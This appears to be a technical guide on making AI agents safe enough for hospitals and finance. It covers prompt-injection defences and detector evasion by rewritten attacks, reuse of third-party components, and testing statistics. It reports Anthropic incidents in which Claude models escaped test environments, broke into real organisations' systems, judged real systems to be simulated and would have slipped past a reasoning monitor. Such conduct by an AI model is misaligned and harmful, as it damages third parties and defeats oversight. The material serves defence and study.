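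Some of the lost tasks conflict with the policy. One banking task tells the agent to read a landlord's notice and follow its instructions precisely, which is what the policy exists to prevent. Others failed because GPT-4o mixed up variable names or opened data it did not need. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES beat the ordinary agent with checks by 16 percentage points instead of 8. Both models are old, so current ones may lose fewer tasks.

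The zeros in the last column depend on a judgement about which attacks count as successful. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues examined the disputed cases for all the agents and excluded those in which the policy blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or the attack changed only some text. A hospital that relied on an agent's summaries would probably count altered text as a failure.

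### What the guarantees assume

Both designs trust the user's request. If someone in the accounts office pastes a supplier's email into the request, the supplier's words get the highest integrity level. FIDES also trusts its tool descriptions, which often come from outside companies.

The labels have to be right, and labeling was easier in the experiment than it would be in practice. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if some attack in AgentDojo used it, but a real team doesn't know which fields attackers will choose. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if any transaction looked suspicious. The agent changed it because of one large payment, without reading its description. FIDES allowed this because it treated amounts as trusted, even though the sender chooses the amount.

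*CONTINUITY* (2026) warns that a compromised adapter, software that connects two components, may discard the label showing a value's origin before the check that needs it. The team should therefore send a value marked as untrusted through the whole route and confirm that the mark is still there at the final check.

The guarantees cover the direct movement of data but not everything an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that reads a secret number and fetches a web page that many times, so anyone who can see the website's log learns the number. Costa and colleagues considered blocking such indirect leaks but decided that doing so would rule out too many ordinary tool calls.

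Finally, as *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) points out, a label records where a value came from, not whether it is correct. The electricity company's register of lines would have the highest label even though it is out of date, because the company's own clerk maintains it.

### Detectors

A detector is usually a classifier that screens incoming text for anything that looks like an injected instruction. It is easy to add to an existing agent and needs no labels or policies. But its error rate depends on how hard the attacker tries.

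Ma and colleagues measured this by having another model rewrite each attack over six rounds, using only information about which attempts had succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, a detector called PIGuard blocked all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but let 28 per cent of the rewritten ones succeed. With another detector, DataFilter, the attack success rate rose from 12.6 to 33.4 per cent. PIGuard did worst when the user's request left the choice of actions to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. The rewritten attacks succeeded 54 per cent of the time on these requests, against 17 per cent when the request spelled everything out. A malicious item on a to-do list is hard to detect because it looks like any other item.

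Detectors also block harmless text. PIGuard and a similar product, ProtectAI, cut the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model.

Some models resist injection well even with no added defence. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 in that condition. But an attacker can keep trying. If each malicious email independently has a 1 per cent chance of working, someone who sends 100 has a 63 per cent chance that at least one works.

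A policy that refuses any account number from an email will do so however the attacker words the email. If the label or the policy is wrong, the defense fails every time, but a reviewer can look for such mistakes in the code before deployment. A detector is still worth having as a second layer, particularly against attacks that only distort a summary, because labels may let these through.

### Newer designs

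Several designs from 2026 are intended to keep the firm checks while letting agents complete more tasks. ROPE, from the same group as AutoDojo, leaves the agent mostly unrestricted and focuses its checks on sensitive values such as recipients. According to *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), ROPE accepts such a value only if it can trace the value to the user, a source the user authorised or an authoritative record.

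Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced the success rate of rewritten attacks from 59.1 per cent without a defence to 2.9 per cent, while task completion fell from 46.7 to 43.3 per cent. Task completion fell more with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 36.7 to 25 per cent. These are strong results, but they come from ROPE's own developers.

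ToolFence, from November 2026, has a model turn the user's request into a list of permissions before the agent reads anything untrusted. Each permission covers a tool, its effect, where its inputs may come from and how often the agent may use it. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the list. On AgentDojo with the Qwen3-max model, attack success fell from 21.2 per cent to zero, while the share of tasks completed fell by two percentage points. Li and colleagues measured a running-time overhead of 1.63 times, against 12.95 times for CaMeL.

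ToolFence causes few tasks to fail, partly because a second model can grant permissions missing from the original list. This helps when a task develops unexpectedly, but an attacker who can influence the agent's proposals may also be able to persuade the reviewing model to grant a permission. A team should treat each grant as a model's judgement and not allow grants for actions at the top level.

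### An invoice from inbox to payment

Suppose the accounts office asks the housing association's agent to pay the lift company's March invoice. The invoice arrives by email as a PDF, with an order number, an amount of £4,180 and a bank account that differs from the one on file. It also includes a request for a list of tenants.

| Step | Level of the data | What should happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
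| The office makes its request | High | The agent plans the payment |
| The email and PDF arrive | Low | The scaffold stores them where the planning model cannot read them |
| A quarantined model extracts the order number, amount and account | Still low | The values keep their labels |
| Code compares the order number and amount with the purchase order | Raised if they match | The agent may use the amount |
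| Code compares the account with the supplier register | Low, because they differ | The payment stops until a person has checked |
| The invoice asks for a list of tenants | Low | Nothing happens, because the plan has no such step and the supplier may not read the list |
| The agent calls the payment tool | High for every value | The payment goes through |

Extraction doesn't raise the integrity level of the data, because it doesn't correct a false account number. The amount can go up a level because it matches a purchase order that the association wrote itself. The code that compares them is a Clark–Wilson procedure, so it needs the same level as the payment tool. For this check, the purchase order needs that level too. If the association's orders are normally level 2, as in the earlier table, a manager has to approve this one before the code can rely on it.

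Agreement between sources corroborates a claim only if the sources are independent. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* proposes counting the separate parties that control the sources instead of counting documents. Three emails from the lift company's address would count as one source, since whoever controls the address could have written all three.

The code should also record that the association has paid the invoice. *CaMeLoT* notes that CaMeL's policies have no natural way to express rules about a whole run, so a policy that checks only the current call could approve the same payment twice.

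An employee should check the new bank account by phoning the lift company on the number in the register, not the one on the invoice, and update the register if the change is real. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, recommends tying each approval to the exact item that the person reviewed and checking it again immediately before the action. Here, the approval should cover one account number and one amount, so that nobody can change either between the phone call and the payment.

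Koch also limits what each kind of evidence can establish. A virus scan can show that the PDF contains no known malware, but it can't raise the account number's integrity level. Human attention is limited too, and Li and colleagues warn that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts. The association should therefore ask for approval when an account changes, not for every invoice.

The agent may save a note such as "lift company has new bank details". If the employee has not confirmed the change, the note must keep the low-integrity label of the email it came from. Otherwise, in April, the agent will treat the supplier's claim as one of the association's own records, and the payment policy will not block a payment that relies on it.

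## Admitting reused and third-party components

Few teams write every component of an AI agent themselves. The hospital would probably rent its model, download a document reader and buy a drug database. Each would come with some evidence, such as test results, a certificate or years of use elsewhere. That evidence describes one version of the component, doing one job, with particular inputs and in a particular environment. A team that gives the component a new job has to work out how much of the evidence still applies.

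### Ariane 5: sound code on a different rocket

On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded on its first flight, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry report, traces the loss to software reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's motion and orientation. One function aligned this system before launch. On Ariane 4, the function kept running briefly after lift-off so that if a countdown stopped in its last seconds, the crew could restart the countdown without a fresh alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. Launch crews used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that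 worked.

The function converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large. Seven variables in the program could have failed in this way. The developers protected only four of them, to keep the computer's load below 80 per cent. They believed physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep the other three in range, which was true on Ariane 4.

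The error shut down the unit's processor, as the specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down 72 milliseconds earlier for the same reason. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats two or more supposedly independent safeguards. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

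A test with the new flight path could have exposed the fault on the ground. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. They also considered the real unit already qualified, and used a substitute for it in their simulations of the whole flight. Lions recommends running only the functions needed during flight, and searching the software for every hidden assumption about the values it will receive.

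### The admission routes in the standards

Safety standards allow developers to reuse software that they did not write to the standard themselves. The main routes demand different evidence.

| Route | What it suits | What the team must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software of unknown provenance (IEC 62304, for medical devices) | Ready-made software, or older software without adequate development records | What the device needs from the software, what the software needs to run, and that its known faults are acceptable |
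| Safety element out of context (ISO 26262, for cars) | A component that its supplier developed for safety-related use without knowing the final product | Every assumption the supplier made holds in this product |
| Qualification of existing software (ISO 26262, with a similar route in IEC 61508) | An unmodified component whose developers did not follow the standard | The component meets written requirements, including when something goes wrong |
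| Proven in use (ISO 26262 and IEC 61508) | A component with a long and well-recorded service life | The component and its conditions of use are nearly the same as before, and dangerous failures were rare enough |

The name "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) is slightly misleading, because a manufacturer may know exactly who wrote the software. In the upper two of IEC 62304's three safety classes, the manufacturer must specify the functions and performance it needs from the SOUP, and the hardware and software the SOUP depends on. If a failure of the SOUP could contribute to a hazard, the manufacturer must also review the supplier's published list of faults for the version it uses. These rules require little information about how the supplier worked, so the manufacturer's own tests and safeguards have to provide most of the assurance. A manufacturer can't avoid the standard by classifying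 its whole software system as SOUP.

A rented language model fits the definition, but it is awkward to admit this way. The manufacturer has to identify the exact version, but the provider may update the model without changing its name. The hospital should ask for a version that stays fixed until it agrees to a change. Developers' system cards can serve as part of a fault list, though they describe tendencies and rarely give the precise conditions that trigger an error.

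A safety element out of context comes with better information. For example, the supplier of a steering controller doesn't know which cars will use it, so the supplier assumes some safety requirements and conditions, develops the controller on that basis, and writes the assumptions down for the carmaker. The conditions that the carmaker must make true are called assumptions of use. If one is false, someone has to change the car or the controller and then check what else the change affects.

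For a dose-calculation library, the assumptions of use might include weights in kilograms, adult patients only, and no more than 50 requests a second. The hospital could test each of these. If a similar list for Ariane 5 had included the largest horizontal speed that the conversion could handle, an engineer could have compared it with the new trajectory in minutes. However, suppliers can list only the assumptions they are aware of.

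To qualify a component, the team writes requirements for it and runs new tests to show that it meets them, both in normal operation and in fault conditions. At ASIL D, the team must also measure how much of the code the tests exercise. The result is valid only while nobody changes the component. IEC 61508's version also requires evidence that functions the new system doesn't need can't stop it from meeting its safety requirements. The team can, for instance, remove or disable those functions. Properly applied, that rule would have exposed the problem with Ariane 5's alignment function.

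A proven-in-use argument relies on field records, and very few software components have enough recorded hours of use to support one at the higher assurance levels. Even a long record is useful only if the component's new operating conditions resemble the old ones.

### How a new setting changes an error rate

Suppose another hospital has used the document reader on 2 million letters and found 20 wrong weights, or one in 100,000. Of those errors, 18 were in the 20,000 letters that were scanned faxes. The software therefore made an error in about one in 1,100 faxes and one in a million typed letters. If half of the new hospital's letters are faxes, it should expect an error in about one letter in 2,200, which is 45 times the other hospital's rate even though the software is identical.

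The general calculation is:

new error rate = sum over all input types of (share of that type in the new use × error rate on that type)

The team needs the old errors sorted by type of input, but suppliers seldom publish this breakdown. If the new use includes a type that never appeared in the old one, such as handwritten letters, the formula has no value for that type, and more data from the old use won't supply one. More Ariane 4 flights, for example, would not have produced a horizontal speed like Ariane 5's.

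The record also has to include the failures. Users report crashes quickly but may not notice a wrong weight that looks plausible. The hospital should ask how the previous user found its 20 errors. The error rate is informative if staff compared a random sample of letters with the originals, but it could be far too low if they waited for complaints.

### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

An assumption of use can also fail because two organisations each think the other has dealt with it. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed the records of 141,006 runs from its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

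In each test, the model had to find a secret hidden in a fictional computer network. A partner company, Irregular, built the test environments. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection until the review. In the most serious case, the model got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

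As in OpenAI's tests, the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that released products have. Anthropic says this is safe only if the test environment keeps the model contained. Containment was therefore an assumption of use for the unprotected model, and Irregular's environment had to provide it. An engineer could have checked containment before the first run by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment.

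The prompt also presented the assumption to the model as fact, so a model that encountered real systems could dismiss them as part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now advises testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". That instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network, whereas a claim that there is no internet becomes false.

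The July review had a similar weakness because it covered only runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have had internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for the evaluator METR, the company found more runs with internet access. In one of these, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems, which brought the number of incidents to four. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

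The wider search is much better evidence because it did not depend on anyone's belief about which environments were sealed. However, it used Claude to judge Claude's own transcripts, which is one reason METR's independent investigation matters. The dates also show that a clean operating history can be misleading. Anyone who judged these environments by their record between January and July would have seen no incidents. Of the three organisations in the July report, the two that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything either.

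Anthropic's explanation has changed too. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. In September it said it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now finds that the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and pursued the task recklessly. When Anthropic recreated one scenario in simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent.

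Anthropic still believes that a sealed network would have prevented all four incidents, but the false premise could have weakened other safeguards. A later test showed that a monitor that reads the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. A monitor that checks network traffic would be harder to mislead this way, because the traffic shows where a connection goes.

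Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and has since resumed them under new rules. Every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards must commit to these practices, which Anthropic also follows internally:

- Run the tests in a hardened environment that by default can connect only to the model, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs begin.
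- Confirm that each task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for one elsewhere.
- State in the prompt which targets and actions are in scope.
- Monitor the runs continuously, and end any run that goes out of scope.

The first rule requires a routine check of the assumption that failed. Anthropic needs to do this check itself as well as get a promise from the partner, because the original problem was that both companies were mistaken about the same environment.

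### The SQLite reference server

Suppliers sometimes say plainly that a component isn't meant for serious use, and people use it anyway. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. To show developers how it works, Anthropic published several example servers, including one that lets a model read and change a SQLite database.

Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes a flaw in this server, whose code mixed outside text into its database commands. Programmers have known how to avoid this mistake for decades. An attacker could use the flaw to place instructions in a database, and an agent might later follow them because it treats its own records as trusted. In terms of the integrity models, the flaw lets low-integrity text acquire a high-integrity label.

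Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June 2025. Anthropic had archived the code two weeks earlier. It replied that a flaw in an archived demonstration was out of scope, and it planned no fix.

By then, developers had copied the repository more than 5,000 times. That number probably overstates the flaw's reach, because the repository also held other example servers. Downloads of a related server better show how people treat such code. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) found a flaw in Anthropic's example server for Postgres, another database. Anthropic had withdrawn that server in July 2025, but its main package still had 21,000 downloads a week in August. Many of those downloads may have come from automated builds, which still matter because they are how forgotten components get into products.

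Trend Micro says the code was clearly labeled as a reference implementation and not intended for production, and the official Model Context Protocol site offers the archived servers for historical reference only. But this warning did not appear everywhere developers could find the code. In May 2026, the package's PyPI page, *SQLite MCP Server*, showed that the maintainers had archived the project and expected no new releases. It also advertised "business intelligence capabilities" and gave installation instructions, without mentioning the flaw.

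Anthropic had a reasonable case for not fixing the code, since it had said what the code was for and nobody can maintain every demonstration. Still, developers are bound to copy examples from the company that created the protocol, because examples are meant to be copied. Anthropic's example server for Git, a system for tracking changes to code, was also meant to show developers how to connect models safely. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) reports that default installations of versions of the server released before 18 December 2025 had several security flaws.

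A team that finds a reference server in its agent should set the server's level by tracing hazards, as it would for any other component. If the dosing agent looked up drug limits through the SQLite server, the server would need level D, whatever its intended use.

### MONAI Label

MONAI Label is an open-source server that research teams use to label medical scans and train imaging models. By default it runs without a login, which is convenient when only colleagues can reach the server but dangerous on an open network. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that versions up to 0.8.5 also have a flaw that lets anyone who can reach the server write files outside its storage folder. In September 2026, attackers used this flaw to take full control of a university's server. Amazon discovered the campaign and disclosed it in November.

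The attackers had given AI agents a list of university servers and let them choose their methods. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, reports that the agents spent about 16 hours on one university's database without success. They also failed on another server after trying more than 30,000 password combinations. With MONAI Label, they went from mapping the application to writing files in about 11 minutes. Requiring a login would have given the agents the kind of obstacle that had stopped them elsewhere, although it would not have removed the flaw.

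The confirmed damage is limited to one server, though Amazon suspects that the attackers also got into a second university's network. The flaw has an official severity score of 9.8 out of 10. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 23 November. According to Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026), federal civilian agencies had three days to deal with it.

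The maintainers added the fix to the source code on 19 October, but on 21 November their security advisory still listed no corrected version, and the newest package dated from 2024. On 26 November, Jack (2026) advised users in Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* to upgrade to version 0.8.8, while an automated summary in Intruder's *CVE-2026-133968* (2026) gives 0.8.6 as the corrected version. The maintainers may have published several releases between 21 and 26 November. A team should confirm the corrected version in the project's own advisory and then check which version it has installed.

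If a hospital trains a diagnostic model on labels from a labelling server, anyone who controls the server can change what the model learns. The server therefore needs the level of a tool that can insert an error, even if the hospital thinks of it as a research tool with no effect on patients. The hospital should also restrict the account that the server runs under, because the flaw let attackers write only where that account could write.

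### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

A team can assess a component more easily if its supplier has to cooperate. Article 25 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies AI systems, tools, services, components or processes for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

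Suppliers who offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, such as the maintainers of a document reader, do not need an agreement with the provider of a high-risk system. This exception does not cover general-purpose AI models, so a company that publishes one under an open licence still needs an agreement.

The exception is sensible, because volunteers could not negotiate with every company that downloads their code. But it leaves the provider of the high-risk system fully responsible for components whose authors have no obligations to it. LiteLLM, MONAI Label and the SQLite server are all open source, so the provider has to produce the missing evidence for components like these or pay someone else to do it.

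Article 25 also covers changes of purpose. If a company takes a general-purpose assistant that was not high-risk and uses it to screen job applicants, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then cooperate, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Buyers should look for such a statement before building, since it may mean they get no help.

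The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it along with the other rules for high-risk systems. It is now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and toys. Until then, a buyer can ask for the same information in an ordinary contract.

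### Raising a component with machine-checked proofs

If the evidence for a component is insufficient, the team can do the missing work itself. For the highest assurance levels, this can include formal proof, in which a computer checks a mathematical argument that the code has some property. Such proofs used to take too much work to be practical for ordinary libraries. Verifying the seL4 kernel, for example, took about 20 person-years.

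AI has reduced the work needed to verify reused components. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that Claude sometimes had to fix bugs in a library first. The proofs give teams a realistic way to raise the assurance of components that came with little evidence. Teams don't need to trust the model that wrote the proofs, because a computer can check them.

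A team still has to check what each proof covers. In one of Anthropic's examples, which concerns a library for RISC-V chips, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs. The team's own program may also call the library in ways that the test programs do not.

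A proof of memory safety also doesn't show that a component's output is correct. A document reader with such a proof could still drop the decimal point from a patient's weight. Ruling that out would require a mathematical definition of reading a weight correctly, which is hard to write for typed letters and close to impossible for faxes. Where Claude repaired a library, the proof applies to the repaired code, not to older releases that a team might install.

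Proofs also have assumptions of use. An engineer could have correctly proved that Ariane 5's conversion would never overflow if horizontal speed stayed within Ariane 4's range, and the rocket would still have exploded. But the proof would have stated that range as an explicit condition, which a reviewer could have compared with the new trajectory.

Proof is therefore worthwhile for a small component with a precise job, such as code that compares a dose with its limit. It can also remove whole classes of security flaw from a parser that reads malicious files. If a component's job is hard to define, the team will gain more by isolating it or giving it less to do.

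### An admission checklist

A team should complete the checks below before adding a component to the system. The right-hand column shows how they apply to an open-source document reader that the hospital wants to use in its dosing agent.

| Check | The hospital's document reader |
| --- | --- |
| Identify the exact version and where it came from | Record the version and a checksum, and install from a stored copy |
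| Set the level from the new job | Level D, because a wrong weight raises both the dose and the limit |
| Find out what the supplier meant it for, and who fixes its faults | Look for words such as "example", "research" or "archived", and see how long the last security fix took to reach a release |
| List the assumptions of use, and test each one here | Try letters that use a decimal comma, give weight in pounds or mention two patients |
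| Compare the old conditions with the new ones | Count how many of the hospital's letters are faxes, and ask for the error rate on faxes |
| Inspect the default settings | Install it as delivered, and try to use it from an account that should have no access |
| Remove functions that the job does not need | Turn off scripts inside PDFs and the fetching of web links |
| Check official notices for known flaws | Search the project's advisories and CISA's catalogue, for the reader and for every library it uses |
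| Decide what will trigger a new review | A new version, a new type of letter or a new permission |
| Name the person who accepts what is still missing | The hospital's head of clinical safety, in writing |

The reader would probably fail at level D, because nobody has evidence that any software reads faxed weights that reliably. The hospital could still use it if nurses weighed each patient and entered the result directly, and the dosing agent ignored weights in letters. A misread weight could then no longer affect a dose. The hospital would then trace the reader's other outputs in the same way, and run it under an account that cannot write to the medication record.

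## Using a model that cannot reach the required level

The hospital can have nurses weigh patients instead of relying on a document reader, but the dosing agent can't work without a model. The model also often has the weakest assurance of any component. A reviewer can compare the dose-limit checker's code with its specification line by line, but nobody wrote the rules that a trained model follows, and there is rarely a complete statement of the right output for every input.

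ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, lists the lack of a specification and limited test coverage among the problems of verifying AI. It says developers can show that a model is compatible with safety requirements if science already explains how its inputs determine the right output. But people often use AI because they have no such explanation. Developers then have to rely mostly on tests, which can support only modest claims.

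### The rule of three

Suppose a team runs n trials and sees no dangerous errors. If the model's true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

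p ≈ 3/n

In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), an AI tool that writes engineering models passed all 604 of its tests. By what statisticians call the rule of three, this shows with 95 per cent confidence that the tool fails less than about 0.5 per cent of the time on cases of the same kind.

| Error rate to rule out | Failure-free testing needed |
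| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 trials |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 trials |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 trials |
| One failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years on one machine |

If the dosing agent proposes 300 changes a day, the hospital needs 100 days to collect 30,000 real cases. A pharmacist who spends five minutes working out the right answer to each case needs 2,500 hours. A single dangerous error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same 30,000 trials would rule out only rates above about 1 in 6,300. If the team retrains the model to correct the error, it must restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

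A good model can also fail this test. A model that errs on average once in 100,000 cases, a tenth of the error rate the target allows, has a 26 per cent chance of making at least one error in 30,000 cases.

### Why the highest targets are out of reach

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the testing time for a flight system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. The expected time to the first failure is 1.14 million years when testing on one machine and 114 years when testing on 10,000.

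Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem either, because the frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command and control system whose average time between failures grew 3.6-fold while the total testing time grew nearly 12-fold. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

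According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000. Anyone who believes after so short a test that the program will typically run for a million hours before failing must have believed it almost as strongly before the test. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but accepts that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate very high reliability.

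Testing can take far less time when a system handles few inputs, which helps some AI teams. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to about 16 months. An agent that makes a few hundred decisions a day is closer to this case than to a flight computer, and a team can test many copies of it at once. However, Butler and Finelli add that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it. For the hospital, the main burden is the pharmacist's 2,500 hours of checking.

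### Trials that do not represent use

The rule of three applies only to cases like those in the test. Developers tend to test the cases they expect, with complete records and an answer that experts agree on. The wards also have patients with missing results, contradictory notes, or two conditions that call for opposite doses.

Suppose the hospital's 30,000 test cases include nobody on kidney dialysis, but 2 per cent of patients on the wards are, and the model makes a dangerous error in one in 20 of their cases. Errors on these patients alone produce an overall error rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times the bound that the test seemed to establish. It would be better to test the model on a random sample of the hospital's own recent cases, including those that are difficult to grade.

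Repeating a test is also different from adding a new case. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer nine times and a harmful one the tenth. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimated failure rates were near zero when each prompt was run only a few times, and settled at a higher level with more runs. Repetition is therefore worthwhile, but its results apply mainly to the prompts tested. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran 90 prompts 100 times each, collecting 9,000 answers from each model. A clean result from such a test would show a great deal about those 90 prompts and much less about any others.

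Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defends testing against critics who consider it nearly worthless. She calculates how much a clean run of 520 prompts should shift the odds between two possible error rates, one half the other. The run shifts the odds towards the lower rate about 14-fold if the rates are 1 and 0.5 per cent, but only 1.3-fold if they are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent.

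Kaur also shows that skilled attackers can get more evidence from each attempt. If an attack works nine times in ten on an unsafe model and once in ten on a safe one, a single failed attempt raises the odds that the model is safe ninefold. In her 0.1 per cent example, the same shift would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts. These figures are illustrative, and the team must know both success rates to do the calculation. The hospital should still include deliberately difficult cases in its tests, but report them separately, because they don't give the error rate on the wards.

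### How the standards place AI in a safety function

TR 5469 sorts AI by how it is used and by how well existing methods can verify it. It defines six usage levels. At A1, the AI is part of a safety system and can make decisions automatically. At D, the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because the developer has separated the two and controls the AI's behaviour. The levels in between cover AI that helps diagnose faults inside a safety system, AI that engineers use only during development, and AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly.

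The report also defines three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology fully with existing safety standards, class II only partly, and class III not at all. A large language model that chooses drug doses is hard to place in class I, because existing standards call for someone to review the logic.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies the scheme to ships that take on hydrogen fuel. The AI estimates the size of a leak and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A separate shutdown system, built with conventional logic, closes the valves when the gas reaches a flammable concentration. The paper places the AI at level D because no forecast error can stop the shutdown.

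That is a sound design, but the rating is debatable. If operators wait because the forecast is reassuring, the AI indirectly makes the shutdown system act more often. The AI and the shutdown system also use the same sensor readings, so a sensor that reads too low could mislead both. The dosing agent has a similar arrangement. Even if the hospital treats only the checker as the safety function, every dangerous proposal from the model is another demand on the checker.

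TR 5469 only gives guidance, but its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to the German standards body DIN's project notice, *Artificial intelligence*, the first part covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. The comment period on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, closed in April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as under development and said no standard yet existed.

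ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, is for carmakers. It covers software and hardware faults, and also unsafe outputs from a model that is working as built, which ISO 26262 leaves out. In February 2026, ISO (2026) listed proposals for two new parts, one on definitions and concepts and the other on general requirements, both at the earliest stage.

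In aviation, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint effort in 2019 to write ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for machine learning in aircraft. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, published guidance in 2024 on AI that assists people or works alongside them. From November 2025 to early 2026, it consulted on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

A team building an agent in late 2026 therefore has no finished general standard for bringing a language model up to the highest assurance levels, but it can use established methods for building a strong function from weaker parts.

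### ASIL decomposition

ISO 26262 lets a team divide a safety requirement between two independent components, each of which can satisfy it alone. Each component may then have a lower level than the original requirement. *Using SIL Arithmetic to Design Safe and Secure Systems* (Menon, Iacovelli and Kirner) lists the permitted splits.

| Original level | Permitted splits |
| --- | --- |
| D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
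| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets is the original level, which still applies when the team integrates the two components and tests them together. If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, each pair adds up to the original level, which makes the splits easy to remember.

For the dosing agent, the realistic choice is D(D) + QM(D). The team would struggle to show that the model meets even level A, so the model gets QM and the checker gets D. The checker then needs as much work as if the model gave no protection, but the team can do that work on a small program instead of a language model.

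The table also shows why a team cannot reach level D by adding more unverified models. A second unverified model is another QM component, and no level may be split into QM plus QM.

All these splits depend on the two components being independent, which the dosing agent's model and checker are not while they share a drug database. The splits also depend on both components continuing to run. If the checker crashes, the model must not go on changing doses, so the record-writing interface should reject any change that lacks a fresh approval from the checker.

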